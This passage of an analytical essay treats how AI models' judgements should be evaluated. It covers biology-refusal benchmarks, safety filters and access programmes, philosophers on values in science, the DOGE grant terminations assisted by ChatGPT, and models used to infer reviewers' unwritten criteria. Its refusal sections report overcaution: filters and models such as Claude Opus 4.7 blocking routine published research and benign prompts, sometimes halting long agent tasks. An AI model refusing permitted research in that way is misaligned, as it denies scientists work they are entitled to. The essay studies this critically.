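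The clearest evidence comes from cases where the refusals change but the model doesn't. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable, the public version, sends life science research questions to another model, while vetted scientists can get answers from Mythos. Pre-training cannot explain that difference, because the two versions share it. In August 2026, Anthropic also rewrote the rules for the classifier that screens Fable 5's biology requests and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the system then diverted about 85% fewer biology requests.

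Refusals can change without announcement. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models on prompts that experts thought a public model should refuse, then retested four of them within weeks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. Almost all of Gemini's refusals in the second test came from a filter, whereas none had in the first.

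Marshall and colleagues also found that Kimi K2.6 refused fewer than 30% of the prompts it should have refused and answered nearly all the harmless ones. This is hard to reconcile with its 91.5% refusal rate on benign prompts in RefusalBench. The prompts differed, but such a large gap suggests that the RefusalBench figure reflects the service or set-up its researchers used. The 3.8 points may therefore be weak evidence about Kimi itself.

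A model may also judge research too risky because of its post-training rather than its pre-training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 further to make GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for approved life science organisations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), this model, unlike GPT-5.5, learned not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it should still refuse requests that would help somebody make a weapon.

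Pre-training could still contribute. If a company builds its filter from a pre-trained language model, the filter may have learned from ordinary text to treat some fields' vocabulary as a sign of danger. To find out, an evaluator would have to test the filter and the model separately, which outsiders can rarely do.

### Refusals that follow the wording

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark that tests agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with files and software. Its 61 Routine tasks come from published research, and its 46 Red-Team tasks are invented requests that resemble research but involve a danger that only analysis reveals. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues recorded whether each refusal came from the model or from a filter in the API, the interface through which programs send requests.

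Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on Red-Team tasks. Nearly every combination refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team tasks, so subtracting the Routine rate from the Red-Team rate, as in Youden's *J*, would give a negative score. Most refusals came from the API filters. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of Routine tasks before the model could start work, while the model itself declined only 4%.

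Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters respond to surface wording. They cite a correlation of 0.91 between the two refusal rates across the 16 combinations, but a strict provider would refuse more of both kinds of task whatever its filter responded to. The stronger evidence is that the filters blocked published research more often than dangerous requests. The Routine tasks contained words such as "pathogen", whereas the Red-Team tasks avoided obvious warning signs. Because the researchers chose the tasks to create this contrast, the result doesn't show how often filters make mistakes on everyday requests. But it suggests that filters will block requests from a field with an alarming vocabulary more often than the field's risks justify.

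### What counts as a correct refusal

Weidener and colleagues present their prompts as legitimate research and state that even the high-risk ones keep a legitimate research context. Yet refusing the high-risk prompts raises a model's *J*. If a model should help with all legitimate research, Grok's 81.7% is an error rate, and the best model in the study is the one that refused least.

The two benchmarks treat very similar requests in opposite ways. In RefusalBench, a model's score rises if it refuses a high-risk prompt for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin. BioSecBench-Refusal includes a Routine task for small proteins that bind to a snake toxin, as in antivenom research, and counts a refusal as a block on legitimate work. Wintermute and colleagues don't consider the Routine tasks perfectly safe, however, and they argue that no single pattern of refusals is correct for every service.

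Weidener and colleagues are evaluating models when they call Grok the "best-calibrated" and the change from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 a "regression", though they could defend *J* itself as a description of how sharply a model distinguishes two classes of target. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered. Both versions refused every high-risk prompt, so the new refusals lowered *J* from 66.7 to 23.4 points.

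The researchers acknowledge that only independent experts could establish whether refusals of borderline prompts were warranted. This barely weakens the claim of regression, because 21 of the 23 new refusals were of benign prompts. A more serious problem is that no expert judged the benign prompts safe to answer either. A rule classed them as benign because the target was a human protein with no flag, regardless of the skill the user was asking for. Anthropic later listed molecular design itself as dual-use, so by the company's standard some of these refusals may have been intended.

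Marshall and colleagues offer a better standard, because 15 specialists wrote the prompts and had to agree on each one. They settled on 398 prompts that a public model should refuse and 144 that it should answer. Subtracting the refusal rate on the second group from the rate on the first gives Opus 4.7 a score of 95.5 − 21.3 = 74.2 points. The published ranges put Opus 4.6 between 80 and 84, and Grok 4.20 between 75 and 78. Opus 4.7 is still worse than its predecessor, but by 6 to 9 points instead of 43, and Opus 4.6 is now ahead of Grok.

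Even this standard depends on who is asking. Marshall and colleagues say models should refuse 149 of the 398 prompts when they come from the general public but answer them for verified researchers. They work at SecureBio, which specialises in biosecurity, so its experts may set a stricter standard than a company that sells research tools would.

### Blocked research and assisted misuse

Youden's *J* gives one percentage point of blocked benign requests the same weight as one point of missed high-risk requests, which is a value judgement. Suppose a service receives 990 harmless requests and 10 dangerous ones, and each model refuses them at the table's rates for benign and high-risk prompts. Grok would block about 30 harmless requests and help with about two dangerous ones. Opus 4.6 would block about 330 harmless requests and help with no dangerous ones. Opus 4.6 is the better choice only if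 helping with a dangerous request is more than about 160 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Someone worried about a pandemic could easily accept that ratio. Opus 4.7 would also help with no dangerous requests, but it would block about 758 harmless ones, so it does worse than Opus 4.6 at any ratio, provided that the benign prompts really are harmless.

Refusals can hinder scientists in ways they notice immediately. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a version of Claude Opus that refused to explain a *k*-mer, a short stretch of genetic sequence, in the same week that it discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. Opus 5.5 later refused to answer a question about removing human material from patient samples, a step that helps laboratories identify infections. A molecular biologist scored answers to the same question from two freely downloadable models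 at 85%. This was one question with one grader, but in that instance the refusal did not keep the information from anyone who could use those models.

Refusals do more damage in long tasks, because a single refusal can stop the whole job. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of refusal, about 40% of jobs will fail. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that users reported sessions stopping midway.

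The case for blocking rests on rarer but much larger harms. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 could give malicious users capabilities they could not find elsewhere. It also argues that legitimate and harmful work can look alike, since making a live vaccine means growing the microbe that causes the disease. In September 2026 the company described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Campbell's (2026) headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, is more definite about the research's purpose, which illustrates how hard it is to judge intent from a request.

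Evidence that assistants help people in the laboratory is mixed. Marshall and colleagues summarise a randomised trial in which models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage in laboratory work related to virology. Few participants in either group completed the whole procedure, so the trial could have missed a real effect, and there were signs that the models helped with some steps. Models have improved a great deal since, and the trial did not test what trained scientists could do with them.

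Checking who is asking can reduce both problems, but it leaves researchers to prove that they can be trusted. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some beneficial work, but the program is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, objects that such schemes leave out ordinary academics, including many in Brazil. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, only organisations in the United States could use it. Two virologists with the same question could therefore receive different verdicts because of where they work.

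## Whether evaluators may decline to say if a model's decisions are right

A researcher can measure how often an assistant refuses to help virologists without judging whether it should have helped them. Many researchers who study models' judgements decline to say whether those judgements are right, usually in a closing section on limitations or ethics. This is sometimes honest modesty, but sometimes they have already made a judgement about what is right.

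### What a study may leave unsaid

An evaluator may decline to say whether a model's verdict is correct, for example whether an article that the model scored 2.5 deserved that score. The evaluator may also decline to say whether a disparity between fields is unfair, or what anyone should do about it. Whether a disparity is unfair is an evaluative question and what to do about it is a prescriptive one, but whether a verdict is correct can be a question of fact once someone has named the reference standard.

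An evaluator can decline to say which model is less biased and still say how models should be used. Thelwall had no expert scores for the 73,489 articles, so does not say which model or type of input was less biased, but recommends using models only to support expert judgement of published research, except perhaps in minor tasks. This advice doesn't depend on knowing which topics the models overrate. Different experts presumably have different biases, which partly cancel out, whereas a single model has the same bias in every decision. If nine experts' leanings towards a topic vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the standard deviation of their average is 0.3/√9, or 0.1 points. Averaging nine runs of one model does not reduce the model's leaning.

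*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) declines to say whether models' moral judgements are correct. The researchers tested whether social pressure changes models' answers to 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 items from a benchmark of moral judgements. They use the benchmark's labels only as an "operational normative reference" that lets them apply one metric to both kinds of question, and do not treat the labels as objective moral truth.

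Whether that is enough depends on the finding. Suppose models yield equally often to pressure towards the benchmark's answer and pressure away from it. Some labels may be wrong, but correcting them would move items between two groups with the same rate, so the finding would stand as long as the mislabelled items resembled the rest. A finding that models resist pressure towards wrong answers better than pressure towards right ones would depend on the labels being right.

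*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) leaves open what counts as fair. Its ethics statement acknowledges that judgements about bias and fairness vary between populations and contexts, and that the findings therefore depend on the benchmarks used. This is reasonable, but "less biased" in the title then has to mean "less biased as measured by these benchmarks".

Resnik goes further and leaves open what counts as harmful. This is legitimate because Resnik's main claim, that pre-training cannot distinguish acceptable patterns from unacceptable ones, holds whichever patterns one considers acceptable.

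### Studies that set limits on use

Some researchers say little about which research is good but a lot about how people may use their results. *AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 35 models propose scientific hypotheses. In one setting, the model received a fixed set of papers, and in the other it searched the literature itself. Three models then acted as critics and scored each hypothesis from 1 to 10 on originality, feasibility, clarity, impact and specificity. The critics had to justify their originality scores against earlier papers that the system retrieved, so an idea could not be scored as original merely because a critic lacked information about similar earlier work.

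The benchmark covers five disciplines, but Mo and colleagues make no scientific claims in any of them. They acknowledge that every score is a model's judgement and that originality is the dimension least supported by human ratings. To check the critics, they rewrote landmark papers in the benchmark's format. These scored 1.00 to 2.24 points above the average for models' own ideas in the same discipline. The check is not conclusive, because the critics may have learned from their training text that these papers were important. Mo and colleagues say the most important validation they have not run is having researchers from each field rate the ideas' novelty.

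They then say that nobody should use the scores to "gate funding, publication, or priority claims", or as a substitute for expert review. They also warn that the models and the literature index over-represent well-indexed, highly cited work in English, so the benchmark may undervalue other ideas. Anyone who uses such systems in funding, they add, should have expert oversight and audit the systems for fairness.

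Boriceanu, Creanga and colleagues (2026) set similar limits in *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research*. They extracted 72,070 suggestions for future work from papers on language technology and had a model judge whether later papers had taken them up. They report "broad patterns, not final judgments" about papers, authors or research areas, and say nobody should use the results to assess individual authors for hiring or funding. But they also publish illustrative rankings of authors, which a hiring committee could still look at despite the ethics statement.

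Both teams make prescriptive claims, but neither has to decide which research deserves money. They can justify a limit on use with only a modest value premise, such as that people should not base serious decisions on a measure whose errors they don't understand.

### The case for declining

The general argument for reporting what a model does and saying no more runs as follows:

1. An evaluator's data describe what a model does, and no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.
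2. There is no agreed standard that could supply the missing "ought".
3. Scientific fields disagree about what good work is, so an evaluator cannot simply borrow a standard from them.
4. Setting research priorities is the job of bodies that answer to the public or to their members.
5. Therefore, evaluators should describe a model's verdicts and leave the rest to others.

The philosopher David Hume pointed out in 1740 that facts about what is don't by themselves establish what ought to be. A moral conclusion therefore needs a moral premise, but evaluators may state one. An evaluator might write: "The model scores surveys 0.4 points lower than the panel did, relative to virus studies. A funder should not mark a field down without a reason. We found no reason. The funder should therefore correct the scores." A reader who disagrees can see which sentence to reject. Hume's point also gives evaluators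 no reason to stay silent about correctness, because whether a score matches a panel's is a question of fact.

The lack of an agreed standard is a better reason for caution, but an evaluator can often test a finding against several standards. Suppose a model scores interview studies 0.6 points below clinical trials. A panel of experimental scientists thinks the gap should be 0.3 points, and a panel of qualitative researchers thinks there should be no gap. Both panels would find the model's gap too wide, so the evaluator can call it too wide without taking sides. If the model's gap were 0.2 points, the experimental scientists would find it too narrow and the qualitative researchers would find it too wide, so the evaluator would have good reason to decline to say which panel was right.

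Because fields disagree, a computer scientist who audits a model may also be unable to tell a good ethnography from a poor one. The obvious remedy is to invite ethnographers to join the audit. And if no standard can compare an ethnography with a virus study, nobody can justify using a model to rate both on one scale and fund whichever scores higher. This premise therefore leads to a strong recommendation against ranking across fields, rather than to silence about the model's decisions.

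The sociologist Max Weber gave the classic defence of leaving priorities to others. In a 1904 essay on objectivity in the social sciences, he argued that people cannot learn from an empirical science what they should do, only what they can do and, sometimes, what they want. In the lecture *Science as a Vocation* (1917), he added that professors should not promote their politics in the lecture hall, where students cannot answer back. Evaluators are in a similar position, since a funder may be unable to separate their statistics from their own preferences. Unlike a research council, an evaluator usually does not have to defend its choices to a government and to applicants.

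But Weber ruled out less than this defence requires. He thought science could show people which means would achieve their goals, what side effects those means would have, and whether their goals conflicted. On this view, if a funder wants to support surveys as much as past panels did, an evaluator may tell it that using a model will work against that aim, though the choice of aim remains the funder's.

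The premise also depends on an accountable body making the decision. An editor who privately pastes abstracts into a chatbot and rejects the lowest-scoring papers sets priorities that no one has agreed to. An evaluator who stays silent out of respect for accountable bodies may in practice be deferring to that editor.

### The standard inside a metric

A study that reports only numbers may still contain a judgement about which verdicts are good. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many did not explain which behaviours were harmful, to whom, or why. Resnik quotes its description of analysing bias as "an inherently normative process".

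*Justice After Identity* (2026) concludes that every allegation of bias invokes a conception of justice. This is too strong when field bias is a measurement, since an evaluator needs only a panel's scores to find that a model departs from them. The claim is much closer to the truth when "bias" is an accusation.

Weights are one way for a value judgement to enter a metric. Mo and colleagues count originality twice as much as feasibility and four times as much as clarity or specificity, on the grounds that originality is the scientific core and that the quality of the writing should not drive the ranking. These are two models' scores in the setting where they searched the literature, with a second total in which all five dimensions count equally:

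| Dimension | GLM-4.5 Air | Qwen3 Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 4.49 | 3.82 |
| Impact | 4.59 | 4.14 |
| Feasibility | 5.60 | 6.55 |
| Clarity | 5.56 | 6.15 |
| Specificity | 4.56 | 5.02 |
| Total with published weights | 4.82 | 4.72 |
| Total with equal weights | 4.96 | 5.14 |

GLM-4.5 Air ranks first with the published weights, but Qwen3 Coder does with equal weights. A funder with a small budget and a two-year deadline might reasonably care more about feasibility than Mo and colleagues do. Their main finding, that stronger models gain more from doing their own searches, held when the weights changed, so the value judgement affects some of their results but hardly affects others.

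They also discard the highest of the three critics' scores on each dimension and average the other two, which guards against an overly generous critic. Discarding the lowest score would instead guard against a critic that misses the value of an unusual idea, and that may be the more serious mistake if the aim is to find new directions.

The choice of outcome has an even larger effect. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which of two papers had received more citations. They built 720,341 pairs, matched by field and date, from 2.1 million arXiv papers. Their best model chose correctly 82.7% of the time, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4.

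The prompt is a factual question about citation counts, but Tong and colleagues describe the model as choosing the better paper, and call what it learned "scientific taste". They defend this step by treating citations as the verdict of the scientific community, and appeal to Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. The comparison is generous to citations, because Hume wanted judges with practice and no prejudice, whereas anyone who publishes can cite a paper, often for a useful method or to disagree with it. A well-designed trial that finds no effect may be excellent work and still receive few citations. Tong and colleagues could not consistently decline to say whether their model's choices are right, because they rewarded it in training for being right as measured by citations.

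A researcher can reply that using a standard is different from endorsing it, as a historian can report what Victorian law counted as a crime without approving of the law. This reply works if the researcher states the standard with the claim. A researcher who writes "The model picks the more cited paper 83% of the time" makes no judgement about taste. The reply fails when the researcher drops the standard but still praises or blames the model, as Weidener and colleagues do when they call the extra refusals by Claude Opus 4.7 a regression.

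Naming a standard does not fully justify choosing it. An evaluator could measure a model against an absurd standard, such as the length of each paper's title, and report the result accurately. Publishing a comparison with citations or expert scores implies that the comparison is worth making, so the evaluator should tell readers why.

### How much evidence is enough

An evaluator who only describes a model's decisions still has to decide when the evidence for a description is strong enough. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this decision depends on values. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist must decide how probable it has to be before accepting it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient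 than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

Suppose a funder suspects that its screening model is biased against surveys, and could ask a person to check every survey proposal that the model rejects. If the model is not biased, the checks waste some reviewers' time, at a cost of 1. If it is biased and nobody checks, the funder loses good projects, at a cost of 4. Let *p* be the probability of bias. The average cost of checking is then (1 − *p*) × 1, and the average cost of not checking is *p* × 4. Checking is cheaper when 4*p* > 1 − *p*, which means

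*p* > 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

If the funder's only option is to scrap a system that saves reviewers months of work, a false alarm might do four times as much harm as a missed bias. The funder should then act only if *p* > 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

The usual 5% significance level matches neither threshold. It limits how often a test will report a bias that isn't there, but it is not a probability that the model is biased. Suppose a bias is as likely as not before the study, and the test would detect a real one half the time. A significant result raises the probability of bias to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. A non-significant result lowers it only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or 34%. The two funders should respond as follows:

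| Result of the test | Probability of bias | If a missed bias costs four times as much | If a false alarm costs four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 91% | Act | Act |
| Not significant | 34% | Act | Do not act |

The funder with more to lose from a missed bias should add the checks even if a study finds no significant bias. An evaluator who reports this result as "we found no bias, so the model is safe to use" has in effect decided that false alarms are more dangerous than missed biases.

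In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to choices scientists make before they reach a conclusion. One example is research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers at different times disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours makes needless regulation more likely, and counting them as healthy makes harm to people more likely.

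Boriceanu and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when two people checked the model's decisions on 200 suggestions for future work. One annotator thought that later papers had taken up 37% of them, and the other 52%. For the 50 closest near misses, the figures were 0% and 46%. The researchers had told the model to choose the stricter label when in doubt, but then counted partial matches as successes. They estimate that later papers took up 50% of suggestions overall, or roughly 37% after a correction based on the stricter annotator. Anyone evaluating a field by how often others build on its ideas could get a noticeably different answer depending on which annotator they trusted.

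In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. He also thought that scientists could not properly weigh how serious a mistake would be, because the same hypothesis may matter in many situations with very different stakes. For example, a mistake about whether a vaccine is free of live virus is more serious if the patients are children than if they are animals. An evaluator who follows Jeffrey would report the 34% and leave each funder to apply its own threshold.

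This is a good answer for the last step of a study but leaves the earlier steps open. The 34% depends on the assumption that bias was as likely as not before the study. If the probability before the study was only 10%, the same non-significant result would lower it to about 6%, and neither funder should act. The evaluator must also accept that the data are sound and that the annotators classified them well. Rudner had already argued that settling on a probability means accepting a hypothesis about how strong the evidence is. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of belief is the same as accepting a hypothesis about it. Evaluators can avoid much of the dispute by reporting the result for several starting probabilities and several ways of classifying doubtful cases.

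Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) recommends that scientists hedge a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it, whatever the stakes. They can give a range, state their assumptions or say only that something is possible. The statement "In these 15 journals, both models tended to give lower scores to articles that mention questionnaires" comes close to that standard. It could still be wrong, but the risk is similar to that of many ordinary claims that people rely on without weighing the consequences of error.

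Hedging works well for descriptions of data, but too much makes a claim useless. "The model may be biased" is true of any model and would not help a funder decide anything. Thelwall's conclusion that at least one of the two models must be biased is a more useful hedge because it gives a funder a reason to check whichever model it plans to use, even though it does not identify the biased one.

Together, Jeffrey's and Betz's arguments show that evaluators can keep most judgements about how serious errors would be out of their conclusions, but only if they report probabilities, ranges and the effect of each doubtful choice. This defence does not cover a study that reports only whether a result was significant.

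### Uses that an evaluator can foresee

Evaluators often have a good idea of how people will use their results. Thelwall expects that if universities used models to assess job candidates' publications, health science departments might appoint more virus researchers and fewer survey researchers. Using models in grant decisions could shift funding in the same way. The effect could be larger in a national evaluation system, because universities would probably run the same model in advance to plan for the evaluation. Researchers might also read about the bias and stop doing survey research.

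Thelwall balances these warnings by noting that human panels have biases too, and that many other pressures affect what researchers do. The value judgement behind the warnings is less well supported. Thelwall argues that survey research must be important because journals would not otherwise publish it, but publication shows only that editors see some value in it, not how many survey researchers a university should appoint.

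A recent American case shows how people can turn a model's descriptions of research into funding decisions. In early April 2025, the US government ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that supports scholars, writers and research institutions. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026), the federal judge in the resulting lawsuits, calls this the largest mass termination of grants in the agency's history.

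Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that staff from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body set up to cut federal spending, used ChatGPT to help find grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). According to Reader Supported News' *The DOGE-ing of the Humanities Is Being Reversed*, Justin Fox, a DOGE staff member, testified that he sent ChatGPT each grant with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt included instructions to respond factually in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no.

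The Miami Herald reports testimony from a former DOGE employee who had not defined "DEI" in the prompts and did not know how ChatGPT understood it. ChatGPT's answers went into a spreadsheet alongside recommendations from the agency's own staff. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that the agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald, then cancelled the grants based on information from subordinates.

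McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026 that the terminations were unlawful, and permanently blocked the government from enforcing them. McMahon found that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE officials had "exercised decisive authority" over which grants to end without the legal power to do so (quoted in SDNY Blog's *The Devil Made Me Do It Defense Rejected*). ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) quotes McMahon's objection to treating "the mere mention of a woman" as a sign that a project lacked merit. One of the projects was about Jewish women who had survived Nazi persecution.

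ChatGPT had the purely descriptive task of saying whether a project related to a topic, and people decided that projects on that topic should lose their funding. "Relate at all" is such a broad test that ChatGPT could have applied it accurately and still flagged a large share of work in the humanities. McMahon objected to the officials' criteria and their lack of authority. A perfectly accurate classifier would not have made the terminations lawful, so an evaluator who tested only ChatGPT's accuracy would have missed the main problem.

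The case is limited as evidence about evaluators. It is unclear how many of the terminations depended on ChatGPT's answers, and nobody has shown that the officials relied on a published evaluation, so there is no evidence that a researcher's silence caused the harm. But after this case, anyone who publishes a tool for classifying grants by topic should expect officials to use it to cut funding as well as to award it. The evaluator could at least report how many answers change when the definition of the topic changes.

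The usual reply, that people who misuse a result are responsible for the misuse, is true, but evaluators can be responsible too. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that scientists have the same general duty as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent about foreseeable consequences. What this duty requires depends on how likely and how serious the misuse is, and on how much effort a precaution would take. A one-sentence warning, like Mo and colleagues' about funding, takes almost no effort. Evaluators can't anticipate every use or make readers obey a warning, so their duty is to give one where the danger is reasonably clear.

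### When silence leaves a practice in place

An evaluator who declines to recommend anything leaves a funder's current practice in place. Human panels keep making the decisions at funders that have not adopted a model, and the model keeps making them at funders that have. An evaluator who regards "no recommendation" as neutral may therefore be favouring the panel at one funder and the model at another.

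Evaluators also apply a standard when they leave a term undefined. When the DOGE employee left "DEI" undefined, the standard became whatever ChatGPT associated with the term, and neither the applicants nor the employee knew what that was. The same happens when an evaluator asks a model for a "quality" score without defining quality.

However, failing to object to a practice is different from approving it, and objecting can also do harm. If an evaluator persuades a funder to drop a model, the decisions go back to reviewers, who may be more biased against the same field. An evaluator who tested only the model doesn't know whether the change would help. This is a strong reason not to require every study of bias to end with a recommendation.

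Evaluators who decline to say whether a model's decisions are right should still make sure readers don't mistake their silence for approval. A company could quote "we make no recommendation about deployment" beside an impressive correlation and let customers assume the model is good. Evaluators can prevent this by naming the missing comparison, for example by writing, "We did not compare the model with the panel it would replace, so our results do not show which would treat surveys more fairly." A funder can then see what to find out before keeping or adopting the model, without the evaluators having to make a recommendation.

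### Which forms of declining survive

Evaluators may decline to say whether verdicts are correct when they have no credible reference standard, or when their finding would hold whichever answers were right. Thelwall's comparison of two models meets the first condition. Evaluators cannot decline if they have already scored verdicts as successes or failures with their own metric. They can still say they doubt the standard, but then they need to describe results as correct by that standard and not call the model accurate or well calibrated in general.

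Declining to say whether a disparity is unfair is easier to defend, because a judgement of unfairness always needs a value premise and readers may reasonably want to supply their own. Researchers usually undermine this position through their wording, for example by leaving fairness open in the ethics statement and then using "bias" as an accusation in the abstract. The design of an experiment can also commit them to a view about fairness. A researcher who swaps the names of universities on a paper and reports any change in the score as a bias has assumed that the name should not affect the score. Most readers will agree, so the researcher loses nothing by stating the assumption.

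Evaluators may leave research priorities to funders, governments and the fields themselves. They may also decline to say whether an organisation should adopt a model if they have not compared it with the alternatives. But they should state the limits of their evidence when they can foresee a serious misuse. Mo and colleagues warned funders against using their scores. They could do so without a theory of which sciences matter most, because they knew that model critics had produced the scores and that no panel of experts in each field had yet checked the critics' judgements of originality.

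## What may be concluded from a model's verdict

When a model gives a survey proposal a low score, the proposal may be weak, the model may tend to mark surveys down, or the model may have absorbed an opinion from people who wrote about surveys. An evaluator can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right, and needs different evidence to test each one.

### Evidence about the research

An evaluator who treats a model's score as evidence of quality needs to know how well the model's scores match good judgements of similar work. For British grant applications, Gemma 3 27B's scores correlated with the reviewers' shared view at about 0.4, after allowing for disagreement between reviewers. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and the model scores a proposal one standard deviation above its average, the best estimate is that the proposal stands only 0.4 standard deviations above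 average in the reviewers' shared view. The score reduces the uncertainty around that estimate by just 8%, to √(1 − 0.4²) = 0.92 of what it was before. The probability that the proposal is better than average rises from 50% to 67%.

A score like this may help a funder sort hundreds of proposals, but it is weak evidence about any one of them. If the correlation doesn't also hold within a proposal's own field, the scores may not help a funder choose between two surveys in that field.

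A project's eventual results would not always settle whether the model or the reviewers judged it correctly. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of a reasonable idea for a vaccine that researchers have to abandon because of unexpected side effects.

### Evidence about the model

Conclusions about the model are easier to draw, because an evaluator can run it repeatedly on many proposals, including reworded versions. The evaluator should record the model's version, its instructions and any other details of how it was accessed.

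A model's explanation of its score is much weaker evidence. When researchers made ChatGPT take sides between schools of sociology, they found no report that gave an article's school as the reason for a low score. A report that criticises a survey's rigour therefore doesn't show that rigour determined the score.

### Evidence about the people who wrote the training text

A model's preference may also reveal something about the people whose writing it learned from, provided the preference came from that writing and not from post-training or a filter. The writing also has to represent the people the evaluator wants to study. Most peer reviews are confidential, so a model may have learned more about surveys from published papers and online arguments than from reviewers. Finally, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the model that these people act on the preference.

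In *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose using models' inherited biases to expose criteria that peer reviewers apply but rarely mention. To try this, they collected reviewers' scores and comments for 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences, mostly in computer science.

The researchers first asked OpenAI's o3-mini why one paper might receive a higher score than another, without showing it any papers. Over 250 runs, it gave 5,000 reasons. They then showed it summaries of 50 pairs of papers, told it which paper in each pair had scored much higher, and asked it for five reasons. A model checked each reason against 5,000 pairs, judging whether the higher-scoring paper was better in that respect. The researchers then repeated the process with 50 pairs that no reason had explained. After four rounds they had 20 reasons,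 and 97% of the pairs fitted at least one of them.

GPT-4o also checked which of the 20 reasons appeared in the human reviewers' comments. These are some of the results:

| Possible weakness of the lower-scoring paper | How often the model suggested it without seeing papers | Pairs it fitted | Reviewers' comments that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks theoretical rigour | 92% | 18% | 57% |
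| Too few tests of robustness | 84% | 28% | 53% |
| Presentation too complicated | 14% | 50% | 45% |
| Unclear relation to earlier literature | 30% | 65% | 50% |
| Requires a lot of background knowledge | 2% | 59% | 7% |
| Few connections with neighbouring fields | 6% | 77% | 1% |

Across all 20 reasons, how often reviewers commented on a reason had a correlation of 0.49 with how often the model suggested it without seeing papers, and −0.14 with the share of pairs it fitted. For three other models, these correlations were similar, at 0.28 to 0.65 and −0.16 to −0.22 respectively. The reviewers' praise and criticism on these points explained only 6% of the variation in their scores. Bao and colleagues conclude that reviewers write about rigour but also reward a good story and links to other work without admitting it.

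However, the model's reasons may differ from the reviewers'. A reviewer might give a paper a low score because its proof contains an error. If the other paper in the pair has more connections with neighbouring fields, the method counts those connections as an explanation, even if the reviewer never thought about them.

Bao and colleagues reply that the model's reasons account for nearly all the differences in score and the reviewers' comments for few, so the model's reasons can reasonably be taken as the ones reviewers leave unstated. But with 20 reasons to try, a model will almost always find one that fits. If each had an independent 30% chance of fitting a pair of papers by accident, 99.9% of pairs (1 − 0.7<sup>20</sup>) would have at least one that fit. To show that a quality affects scores, an evaluator would also need to know how often the model considers the lower-scoring paper better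 on that quality.

The correlation of −0.14 is also fragile because it comes from only 20 reasons. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.55 to 0.32, and leaving out the reason about neighbouring fields changes the correlation to −0.02. Reviewers also mentioned presentation and earlier literature in about half of their comments, so these criteria are not really unwritten.

Earlier surveys cited by Bao and colleagues provide better support. They found that social science reviewers put more emphasis on how a study frames its question than on the rigour of its methods. The agreement between models is weaker evidence, since models trained on similar text could make the same mistake about what reviewers want. A conference could test the claim directly by randomly assigning reviewers one of two versions of a paper, identical except for a passage that links the work to neighbouring fields.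 Until such a test is done, the study is best read as a source of hypotheses about reviewers.

Publishing such hypotheses might help authors game the system. Bao and colleagues answer that researchers at elite institutions already know many of the unwritten rules, so secrecy mainly harms outsiders.

### How much evidence each claim needs

The claims below are in roughly rising order of strength:

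| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This model gave this score. | The saved answer, with the model's version, instructions and settings |
| The model scores two fields differently. | Scores for a fair sample of work from each field, with a margin of error |
| Two models treat the fields differently. | Both models' scores for the same work, after allowing for differences in strictness and spread |
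| The model departs from a named standard. | Scores under that standard for the same work in both fields |
| Pre-training caused the departure. | Tests of the base model and its training text, and ideally a new model trained on altered text |
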